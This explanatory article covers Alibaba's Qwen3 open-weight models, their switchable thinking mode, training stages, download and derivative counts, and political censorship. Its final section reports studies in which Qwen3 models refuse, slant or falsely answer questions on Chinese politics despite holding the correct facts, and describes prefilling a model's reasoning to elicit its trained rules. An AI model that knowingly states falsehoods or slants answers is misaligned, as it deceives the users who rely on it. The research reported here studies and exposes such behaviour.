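# Qwen3: Alibaba's open-weight model family and Western worries about Chinese open models

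## What Qwen3 is and how it switches between thinking and answering directly

Qwen3 is a family of large language models that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, released on 29 April 2025. The Qwen team at Alibaba Cloud built it, two years after Alibaba launched its first chatbot, Tongyi Qianwen. Anyone may download the models, run them on their own machines and alter them. Alibaba (2025) reported over 300 million downloads across all Qwen models by launch day.

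Training a language model sets the billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its behaviour depends on. The model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers. Customers send questions and get back answers, and the company can change or withdraw the model at any time. A company that publishes the weights gives up that control. Anyone with a copy can run the model offline or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples they choose. The resulting model is called a derivative of the original.

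Open source in the strict sense goes further than open weights because the makers also release the data and code needed to rebuild the model. The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes 36 trillion tokens of training text in 119 languages, some of it extracted from PDFs and some written by earlier Qwen models, but Alibaba has not published that text. Someone who has only the weights can test how the model behaves but cannot inspect its training data. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#12)*, singled out SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, as one of the few releases that earn the name "open-source".

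All eight Qwen3 models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that permits modification and commercial use. Some Chinese open models have stricter licences. Lambert and Brand point to a Tencent model from the same summer whose licence forbids any use in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Alibaba has also kept the weights of its later Qwen4-Max closed.

Six of the eight models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. They have 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In *Qwen 3 offers a case study*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) expected the two smallest to run on an iPhone and the 32B model to fit on his 64 GB Mac with room to spare.

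The other two, Qwen3-30B-A3B and the flagship Qwen3-235B-A22B, are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Their layers contain 128 small sub-networks, called "experts", and the model uses only eight of them for each token. The flagship's name gives its total of 235 billion parameters and the 22 billion that are active for each token, or about 9%. (Eight in 128 is only 6%, but other parts of the network run for every token.) This design saves computation but not memory, because any of the experts may be used for the next token. Willison at first wrote that it reduces the memory a model needs, then corrected himself. At 16 bits per parameter, the flagship takes up about 470 GB. VentureBeat's *Alibaba's new open source Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 beats Kimi-2 and offers low compute version* estimates that running the flagship's July update takes eight of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 processors, or four if the weights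 are compressed to 8 bits. Anyone may download the flagship, but it is mostly companies and laboratories that have the hardware to run it.

### One set of weights, two modes

In late 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 showed that a model does much better on hard problems if it first writes out a long chain of reasoning, though this also makes it slower and more expensive. Alibaba had been offering Qwen2.5 for ordinary chat and QwQ-32B for reasoning, so a user who wanted both had to run two models. Qwen3 put both behaviours into one set of weights, which the team calls hybrid thinking. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet already worked this way, but Lambert and Brand credit Qwen with helping to make the approach popular.

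In thinking mode, the default, the model first writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, then gives its answer. There are two ways to turn thinking mode off.

With Qwen3's "soft switch", a user can add /no_think to a message to get a direct answer, or /think to bring the reasoning back. The model follows whichever flag came last. It learned to do this from many such flags in training, so the switch can fail.

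The firmer method uses the chat template, the software that formats a conversation before the model reads it. A developer sets the parameter enable_thinking to false, and the template then starts the model's reply with an empty reasoning block that is already closed. The model itself doesn't change. It continues the text it is given, and *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that training has taught it to go straight to the answer after such a block.

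A thinking budget, which limits the number of reasoning tokens, provides a middle option between the two modes. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software cuts it off, inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must give its solution now, and closes the thinking block. The model then answers from its reasoning so far. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, this ability was "not explicitly trained but emerges naturally" once a model has learned both modes. The flagship's scores on four benchmarks rise smoothly as the budget grows. The report doesn't compare these results with those of a thinking-only model cut short in the same way, so it is less clear whether fusing the modes is the cause.

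The flagship's own scores give an idea of what the switch buys:

| Test | Thinking | Non-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME'25 (competition mathematics) | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 70.7 | 35.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.1 | 62.9 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 92.7 | 89.2 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 95.6 | 96.1 |
| RULER (finding facts in long texts) | 92.2 | 95.0 |

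AIME is an American school competition with 30 questions a year, and the team averaged results over 64 attempts at each. With the same weights, Qwen3 solves four fifths of the questions when it reasons and a quarter when it doesn't. Reasoning improves general knowledge scores only a little, and it slightly lowers scores on retrieval from long documents, which the team suggests may be because it interferes with the search. A user who leaves thinking on for everything therefore pays for many tokens that don't improve the answers.

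These scores are now out of date. In spring 2025, 81.5 put the flagship ahead of o1 (79.2) and DeepSeek-R1 (70.0) and behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (86.7). Less than a year later, Qwen3.5 scored 91.3 on the 2026 edition of the exam. The pattern still appears in a newer model, however. *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark of teamwork under unequal information built around a simulated bomb, ran Qwen-3.8-Flash 216 times at each of three settings. Teams succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. Fewer teams ran out of time under the cap than with thinking off, but wrong actions rose from 97 to 109, so a short budget mainly got teams to act, not to act more accurately.

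### How the team trained both modes into one model

After the initial training on raw text, the two flagships, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through four further stages.

The team first trained the model on worked examples of long reasoning. It collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science that had checkable answers, and removed those that an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, could solve without reasoning. QwQ-32B wrote candidate solutions to the rest, and the team discarded any that were wrong, repetitive or plainly guesswork. It kept the set small because it wanted to teach the model the form of reasoning first and develop its skill later.

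The skill came from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The team used 3,995 problems, chosen to be as hard as possible while still learnable. Over 170 training steps, the larger flagship's score on AIME'24, the previous year's exam, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

At this point the team had only a reasoning model. The third stage, "thinking mode fusion", added the direct mode by fine-tuning on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. The team used the stage-two model itself to generate the reasoning examples, to preserve its abilities as much as possible. The direct examples covered translation, creative writing, role-play and many other tasks. Each contained an empty reasoning block, which is why inserting one later turns reasoning off. The team also placed several flags at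 random in longer conversations to teach the model to follow the latest one.

A second round of reinforcement learning then covered more than 20 kinds of task. It rewarded the model for following instructions, keeping to formats (including the mode flags), using tools and pleasing human readers. Fixed rules graded some tasks. For others, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared the model's response with a reference answer, or a model trained on human preferences scored the response.

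The six smaller models skipped all this and learned from the flagships by distillation. The student model first trains on answers that the teacher generated in both modes. It then generates its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The team compared this second step with reinforcement learning on the 8B model, starting both from a version that scored 55.0 on AIME'24. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one processor running for one hour). Distillation raised it to 74.4 in 1,800, about a tenth as many, though that count excludes the teacher's own training.

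The team also concludes that distillation widens the range of problems a student model can solve. The share it solved at least once in 64 tries rose from 90.0% to 93.3% with distillation, but did not change with reinforcement learning. That gain is one extra problem on a 30-question exam. The gain on the 2025 exam was also one problem, so the evidence is only suggestive.

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the thinking variants of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B sometimes failed to close the reasoning block and kept generating text until they filled their context window, the maximum length of text a model can handle. Without a cap, their benchmark scores fell to nearly zero, so the testers had to impose a budget of 32,000 tokens. A thinking budget is therefore close to a necessity for small models. The report tentatively attributes the problem to too little reinforcement learning at the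 smallest sizes, because the larger models stop much more reliably. This is a guess, but it fits the April 2025 training recipe, in which the 4B model received no reinforcement learning.

### What the fusion cost

The Qwen team measured its 32B model after each stage. These are the scores in thinking mode, except for the last row, which tests both modes together:

| Test | After reasoning training | After fusion | After general training |
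|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| ToolUse (in-house) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| ThinkFollow (switching modes correctly, in-house) | – | 88.7 | 98.9 |

The model became much better at following instructions and slightly worse at the hardest mathematics and programming. Its score on AIME'24 fell by the equivalent of less than one question in thirty. The team conjectures that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the specialised skill, and says it chose to accept the trade-off. The table doesn't show how much of the loss is due to the direct mode, because the last two training stages introduced that mode and many general tasks together. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that varies only the amount of direct-answer data.

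In *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, a paper at a student workshop of the computational linguistics conference ACL, Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on a fixed set of 1,500 long reasoning examples plus 375 to 6,000 short solutions, in three different orders. The more short solutions they added, the less accurate the model became in thinking mode. The amount of reasoning data never changed, so the natural explanation is that the direct-mode examples diluted the training set. However, the short solutions were all for grade-school problems and the long ones for olympiad-level problems, so the easier material may have caused some of the drop in accuracy that the paper attributes to the direct mode.

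Thinking mode also interferes with direct answers. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B with thinking off and found that it still reasoned in the answer that followed the empty thinking block. Its direct answers used words such as "wait" and "hmm" 646 times on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 184 times on AIME'24. The older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, used none on either test. Qwen3-8B's direct answers to the AIME problems were also more than twice as long, at about 4,060 tokens against 1,730.

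With thinking on, the same model produced 83,703 such words on MATH500, so the switch suppresses more than 99% of them. The leaky answers were also more accurate, with 82.9% correct on MATH500 against 59.9% for the older model, though a newer model would probably have done better anyway. The leak hurts customers who turn thinking off to get short, predictable output. It also matters to anyone who assumes that an empty reasoning block means no reasoning took place.

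Wang and colleagues then trained hybrids to see what reduces the leak. Four things helped: using larger training sets, drawing the two kinds of example from different questions, raising the share of direct answers, and teaching reasoning first and fusing the two modes afterwards, as Qwen did. Their recipe cut the length of direct answers on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens to 585. When they went from equal shares to four direct examples for each reasoning one, accuracy in thinking mode on AIME'24 fell from 27.7% to 20.6%, although they report that a larger share of direct answers leaves thinking mode largely unaffected. They held the total number of examples constant, so the model also saw far fewer reasoning examples. Even so, the drop is consistent with Cao and colleagues' result that more direct-answer data makes the direct mode cleaner and the thinking mode weaker.

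### Separate models in July 2025, and one model again

Three months after the launch, the team stopped combining the two modes in one model. It released Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, which only answers directly, on 21 July 2025 and a thinking-only version four days later. Qwen's release log shows that the 30B-A3B and 4B models had been split in the same way by 6 August. In a statement on X, reproduced by VentureBeat, the team said that after talks with the community "we decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode" and would train the two kinds separately "so we can get the best quality possible". Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called this a reversal.

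The new direct model scored far better than the April flagship did with thinking off. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 32.9 to 51.8, and its AIME'25 score more than doubled. The split can't be credited with all of that gain, because the team had also spent three more months improving its data and training.

Junyang Lin, who led the Qwen team at the time, later gave a fuller account in the essay *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. At the start of 2025 the team had wanted more than it shipped: a single model with adjustable levels of effort that would ideally judge for itself how much reasoning a question needed. "We did not get everything right," Lin writes. The hard part was the data, because customers who use a direct model for rewriting, labelling or extracting information want it to be brief, cheap and strict about format, whereas good reasoning means using more tokens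 and exploring alternatives. Lin argues that unless the two kinds of data are mixed very carefully, the thinking becomes bloated and indecisive, and the direct answers become less crisp and more expensive. A merged model also had no obvious benefit for the many commercial customers who wanted only cheap direct answers in bulk. Within a day of the July release, Lambert and Brand had similarly concluded that hybrid training was more trouble than it was worth when one could simply train two models.

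Lin's explanation fits the experiments on fusion well. It does not show that hybrids are a mistake in general, and Lin does not claim that they are. DeepSeek and the Chinese lab behind the GLM models moved towards hybrids in the same year.

Qwen also soon returned to combining both modes in one model, as described in its February 2026 model card for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The model thinks by default, and developers can turn that off with the enable_thinking parameter, the firmer of the two switches from April 2025. The card says that Qwen3.5 does not officially support the other switch, the typed flags.

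Later models also have settings for how much to think. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of quick decisions about images, sound and video, reports that the thinking-mode prompt for Qwen3.8-27B includes an extra line that sets the reasoning effort. It also found that a thinking budget of zero is not equivalent to turning thinking off in Qwen3.8-27B and several Google models with similar switches. When the researchers kept the thinking prompt but supplied an empty thought, these models' accuracy on pictures and video was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower than with thinking turned off.

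Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose weights Alibaba has just released under Apache 2.0, has four levels of reasoning effort and an off setting, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). This is close to the adjustable model the team had in mind at the start of 2025, although the developer still picks the level.

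## How widely Qwen models are used, and what the counts measure

Anyone can copy Qwen3 and run it offline, so even Alibaba doesn't know how many users it has. Outsiders can only count the records left when people download a model, adapt it or pay someone else to run it. Most of those records are on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the most detailed count for language models. Lambert and Brand have a reason to stress China's lead, because their data began as evidence for the ATOM Project, Lambert's campaign for more American open models. But they publish the list of about 1,500 models they track and explain how they count.

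### Three measures

Lambert and Brand mainly measure downloads. Hugging Face counts one whenever a person or program requests a model's files. The company supplied monthly figures for six leading developers from November 2023 to July 2025, and since then Lambert and Brand have recorded every model's total daily. They filtered abnormal spikes out of the older data but not the newer. Their list covers text-writing models released since ChatGPT and leaves out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search. The exclusion matters because news.baeke.info (2026), a machine-drafted digest, reports 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for one small embedding model.

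The second measure is the number of derivatives. A developer who uploads an adapted model can tag it with the name of its base model. Lambert and Brand count tagged derivatives with more than five downloads, excluding copies that only repackage the weights for home computers.

The third is tokens served, the amount of text models process for users. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, gave Lambert and Brand a list of its ten most used open models for each month. This comes closest to measuring use, but it covers only one marketplace. The list can also leave out a developer like Qwen, whose traffic is spread over many models.

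### The results

In September 2025, Qwen passed Meta's Llama, the earlier favourite, with 325.4 million downloads to Llama's 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen had reached 942.1 million and Llama 476.0 million. Chinese models together had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. A year earlier, the American total had been nearly twice the Chinese total.

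Qwen's lead in derivatives is larger. Qwen models were the base of 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026, while Llama's share fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. All Chinese models together had 70%, so Qwen made up nearly all of the Chinese share. Lambert and Brand date Qwen's lead in derivatives to June 2024, but they attribute that month's spike mostly to spam, so the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024 is a safer starting point.

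Lambert and Brand give both 2.04 billion and "over 3 billion" as the total number of downloads over the same period. The first is the sum of the three regional figures, so it is the right total for working out shares. The second covers the whole list of tracked models. Lambert and Brand don't explain the gap. The spike filter and developers outside the three regions may each account for some of it, but this is a guess.

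These figures cover the whole Qwen line, and the original Qwen3 models account for less than a quarter of its downloads. By 23 May 2026, the Qwen models that ranked in the top ten for their size had 1.3 billion downloads. Seven of the eight models from the April 2025 Qwen3 release had about 312 million between them, a third of which came from the tiny 0.6B model. The eighth, 30B-A3B, had too few to make the top ten for its size.

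### Later and outside counts

In August 2026, news outlets reported that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads and cited a new Hugging Face report alongside the claim. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* traced the figure to an emailed statement from Alibaba. Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads so far that year, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

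The outlets also disagreed about what the 3 billion downloads covered. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, attributed them to the past six months, whereas China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) called the figure a cumulative total across all platforms. The cumulative reading fits better, because Hugging Face's 2.045 billion for 2026, plus several hundred million from earlier years, already comes close to 3 billion. If that is right, Alibaba's and Hugging Face's numbers differ mainly in the period and platforms they cover.

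Alibaba also claimed more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice the 151,448 that Hugging Face counted. The total depends heavily on what counts as a derivative. In March Hugging Face (2026) had counted 113,000 in the Qwen family, but over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. Constellation Research quotes a figure from the August report of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, so the growth did not come only from launches. The total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

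Downloads of other users' compressed copies of a Qwen model don't add to Qwen's own count. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) credits those downloads to the original developer. By this count, Qwen had 51% of tracked language-model downloads in September 2026, up from 29% a year earlier, and 38% of its downloads were of other people's copies. An AI system writes the site's articles, so these figures deserve less weight than Hugging Face's own.

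*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025) also counts image and video models. According to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, the paper found that China had 44.2% of downloads of popular new models and the United States had 27.9%. Hugging Face's spring report similarly gives Chinese models 41% of the past year's downloads. These counts all use Hugging Face's download data, so any error in how the site records downloads would affect all of them.

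### Why a download is not a user

Many software teams run automatic tests whenever a programmer changes the code. A test that needs a language model may download one each time, and a small model suits this because it loads quickly. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* states that download counts are "not deduplicated by user". AI World adds that some people download a model repeatedly just to raise its count.

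Download counts can also understate use. A company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and use it for millions of requests. *So Long, GPT-5. Hello, Qwen* reports that Rokid, which makes smart glasses, hosts its own fine-tuned version of Qwen. The questions Rokid's customers ask don't appear in any download count. Counts from other sites also leave out downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's own site for distributing models.

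There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Automated tests especially inflate the figures for small models, where Qwen is strongest. Models under 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and Qwen has 44% of those downloads. Six small Qwen3 models drew 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, as many as OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia and three Chinese labs combined, but it is unknown how many of the Qwen3 downloads came from automated tests.

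The lead looks different when the models are sorted by size. These are total downloads by 23 May 2026, from Lambert and Brand's lists:

| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Most downloaded Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | Qwen3-0.6B, 108M | the same |
| 1–5B | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, 206.8M | the same |
| 7–9B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 152.4M | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 133.8M |
| 10–50B | gpt-oss-20b, 68.3M | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 37.6M |
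| 50–100B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 21.6M | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, 15.3M |
| 100–250B | gpt-oss-120b, 37.8M | Qwen3-235B-A22B, 4.4M |
| Over 250B | DeepSeek-R1, 24.8M | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, 3.8M |

Qwen has the most popular model in only the two smallest of the seven size classes. In the middle classes, it partly makes up for this with several popular models. Above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads. Qwen also seems to lack a clear lead at some smaller sizes, although Lambert and Brand treat the largest sizes as the only exception. In their list of the ten most downloaded models with 50 to 100 billion parameters, Meta's have 47.9 million downloads and Qwen's 28.1 million.

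The Qwen3 flagship, whose benchmark scores Alibaba advertised, has about one twenty-fifth as many downloads as the 0.6B model. Download counts understate the flagship's importance, since a company that runs a model that large probably uses it a lot.

### Do the measures agree?

Lambert and Brand acknowledge most of these problems. Their reply is that all the usage data they can find correlates strongly with downloads and shows the same trends. They don't give a correlation coefficient, but their figures allow a rough check:

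| Measure | All Chinese models | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, total to March 2026 | 56% | 46% |
| New derivatives, February 2026 | 70% | 69% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 72.7% | at most about 14% |

The last figure for Qwen is the Chinese share minus DeepSeek's (31.1%) and the phone maker Xiaomi's (27.2%), so it may include other Chinese labs.

The reply therefore holds for comparisons between countries, but not for those between companies. Chinese models have overtaken American ones on every measure. Qwen dominates derivatives and leads in downloads, but it has only a small share of the one measure that tracks actual use. Xiaomi's model reached over a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens within about a month of its release, with no comparable rise in downloads.

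However, OpenRouter's counts miss much of the market. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, now processes over 40 trillion tokens a day for customised models alone. OpenRouter's customers also choose among models that someone else runs, so they have little reason to pick one small enough for a laptop. Lambert calls all existing measurements of adoption "incredibly imprecise".

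### Adjusting for size and age

A raw count favours small models and those that have been out for a long time. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) compares each model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads model m has had t days after release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count at the same age among leading models in the same size class, b. A score above 1 means the model has had more downloads than the tenth-placed model had at that age. The score uses tenth place rather than the average because one extremely popular model can distort an average.

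Thirty days after release, Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 2.7 million. A relative score divides each model's downloads by those of the tenth-placed model in its size class at the same age. For models of 1 to 5 billion parameters, the tenth-placed model had 500,000 downloads, so Qwen3.5-4B scores 4.8. For models of 100 to 250 billion parameters, it had about 206,000, so gpt-oss-120b scores 13.1. After 180 days, gpt-oss-120b's score had risen to 20.3.

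Qwen's large models also do well on this metric. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scored 7.3 at thirty days, and the American model scored nearly twice that. But recent models have an advantage, because total downloads grew sixfold in the year to March 2026 and older models were released into a much smaller market. RAM also includes automated downloads, because it uses the same counts.

### Why developers chose Qwen

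People usually attribute Qwen's popularity to its range of sizes, permissive licence and steady supply of new models. Willison noted that Alibaba also worked with the makers of almost all the popular programs for running models so that they supported Qwen3 from launch day. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* gives quality as the main reason, saying that Chinese open models had scored highest on most benchmarks for over a year.

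No one has tested these explanations against each other, but comparing Qwen with its rivals helps. DeepSeek's models are strong and their MIT licence is as permissive as Qwen's, yet they attract few derivatives. DeepSeek lacks a broad range of small models that people can afford to retrain. Meta offered small models, but with more conditions. Llama 4 requires products to display "Built with Llama" and derivatives to carry the name, according to Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026). Meta also released few new models after Llama 4. Qwen's range of small models seems to separate it from DeepSeek, while its licence and pace of releases help to separate it from Meta.

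Frequent releases probably matter more for derivatives than for downloads. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, released in September 2024, was still the second most downloaded model in its class in May 2026. Once a company's software or a course's exercises use a model, people keep downloading it long after better ones exist.

Some well-known organisations say they build on Qwen. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen, alongside models from OpenAI and others, and praised Qwen as fast and cheap. A month later AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Qwen3-32B. Earlier versions had used Llama and Google's Gemma.

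## Political censorship in the models' answers

A developer who builds on Qwen3 inherits whatever Alibaba trained it to do with questions about Chinese politics. Answers to these questions can go wrong in four ways, and a test for one can miss the others.

Qwen3 models may refuse politically sensitive questions or answer them falsely. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 16 provocative prompts in Chinese on subjects such as Tiananmen and Tibet, and it refused four. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur cultural traditions, and it falsely replied that the government "has always been committed to protecting and promoting" them.

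The other two, leaving out facts and slanting the account, often occur together. The China Media Project, a research group, asked Qwen3 about China's international reputation. The answer left out opinion polls, although a 2025 Pew survey had found views of China broadly negative, though improving. It contained only praise, including for China's renewable energy and poverty reduction. Slant is the hardest of the four to measure because every statement in a slanted answer can be true.

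### Weights and service filters

Training can put any of these behaviours into the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets them, even when running it offline. A company can also run a filter on its own service that blocks certain questions or answers, but the download doesn't include that filter.

*SeekerGym* (2026), a benchmark of how well models search for information, reports that Alibaba Cloud's filter blocked some of its tests of the flagship Qwen3-235B-A22B. The filter blocked every step of the work on Wikipedia articles about three former Chinese leaders, Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang and Li Peng. Nearly 98% of all blocks were on articles about Chinese history.

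Filters can also block questions unrelated to politics. According to *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), DeepSeek's filter rejected five questions about the finances of Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 20 questions on Moonshot's own service, six of them about Nintendo, but answered all 20 through another provider. Qwen3-Max refused no questions, but the researchers used it only through an outside provider.

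A test of a Chinese company's own service therefore can't show what is in the weights. The experiments on Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B used the published weights, so they are better evidence of how the downloaded models behave.

### What a public AI service in China must do

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that, among other things, incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) by CEIAS, a think tank in Slovakia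 that studies Asia.

*Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) describes the test set by a February 2024 technical standard. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. CEIAS adds that providers must keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, and that a successor standard took effect in November 2025.

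The 5% limit discourages companies from refusing anything that looks political. An answer that keeps to the official line can also count as acceptable, so the test allows slanted answers as well as refusals. The Measures mention both screening content and retraining models, so a company may use filters, training or both.

### The PNAS Nexus study

Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in the journal PNAS Nexus in February 2026, compared four Chinese models with five American ones. Pan and Xu drew 145 questions on Chinese politics from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked pages of the Chinese Wikipedia and events that censors had removed from social media. They generally asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and in English, but tested Baidu's Ernie Bot only in Chinese.

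With Chinese prompts, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models, versions of GPT and Llama, refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals.

The difference in errors was smaller. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it missed the key parts of the correct one. Between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' answers did so, compared with 6% to 10% of the GPT models'. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

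The study tested no version of Qwen, and seven of its nine models date from 2023. Pan and Xu also warn that the study is observational, so it shows that models from China behave differently but does not establish that regulation causes the difference.

One rival explanation is that the models learned from censored text. Chinese censors have removed a great deal from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on what remains may know less about these subjects. The 2024 standard also keeps blocked material, including Wikipedia, out of the training data.

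Thirty of the 145 questions covered less sensitive matters that people in China can discuss in public. On these, the Chinese models refused much less often, and the gap with the American models shrank. Pan and Xu argue from this that neither technical weakness nor training data fully explains the gap. The result is good evidence against technical weakness but weaker evidence against censored training data, because censors mainly remove material on sensitive subjects, and a model trained on what remains would show much the same pattern.

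Comparing languages gives better evidence of the cause. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, the difference between languages should be large.

Some evidence also comes from Qwen itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared Qwen2.5's base model with the version trained to follow instructions. The researchers adjusted the base model until its internal activity matched that of the instruction-trained version on harmless text. The two models still matched on other subjects but diverged on politically sensitive Chinese ones. This suggests that the later training treated those subjects differently, though the researchers make no claim about intent.

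### What the China Media Project found

The China Media Project wrote the opening of Qwen3's reasoning to see how the model arrived at its answer about China's reputation. The opening had the model recall its "fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China" and begin a numbered list, which Qwen3 continued with rules such as "Keep the answer positive and constructive" and "Avoid any negative or critical statements". The list stayed the same over several attempts.

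This list is not a leaked instruction from Alibaba. The opening stated that the model had learned rules about China, and a language model will usually write a plausible continuation whether or not such rules exist. The opening may also have made the answer more favourable than an ordinary user would get.

The comparison with other countries is more convincing. When the researchers replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the model wrote that it should be neutral and objective. For a question about human rights in China, it listed rules about stressing progress and avoiding criticism, but for other countries it wrote that it would give both positives and negatives. So the model does treat China differently, even if the wording of its rules is partly made up. The China Media Project says it is still testing the method.

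### Qwen3-32B sometimes gives the correct answer

Casademunt and colleagues chose Qwen3 to study how to detect dishonesty in models because they would not have to train it to lie. They generated 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Taiwan and the Great Leap Forward, and had Qwen3-32B answer each five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions it answered least accurately and used 90 of them for the main test.

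For the correct facts they relied on GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship. They took over 1,500 facts from its answers and checked them with a Google model. Each model then answered every question ten times, with these average results:

| | Qwen3-32B, thinking | Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts mentioned | 48% | 25% | 82% |
| Answers that contradict at least one fact | 37% | 44% | 4% |
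| Refusals | 7% | 19% | 0% |

The comparison favors GPT-4.1 mini, because the facts came from its own answers. The Qwen3-32B figures are also weak evidence of how often that model gives false answers in general, because the researchers picked the questions on which it did worst. Turning thinking off made little difference to Qwen3-32B's honesty.

Over ten attempts at the same question, Qwen3-32B stated 74% of the facts correctly more often than it contradicted them, and only 6.5% never came up. The model therefore has much of the knowledge that its false answers contradict. When the researchers presented its answers as another model's work, this time with thinking off, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones as false and only 8% of the truthful ones. Gaps in the training text can't easily explain these results.

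### Newer models refuse less but slant more

Qwen3.5-397B did worse than Qwen3-32B on questions chosen for the older model's failures, so the problem did not end with Qwen3. In smaller models, it seems to have changed form. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested models that read both text and images. They asked about photographs and people connected with sensitive subjects, in Chinese and English, and had an AI judge assess 2,412 answers from each model:

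| Model | Refused | Favoured the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
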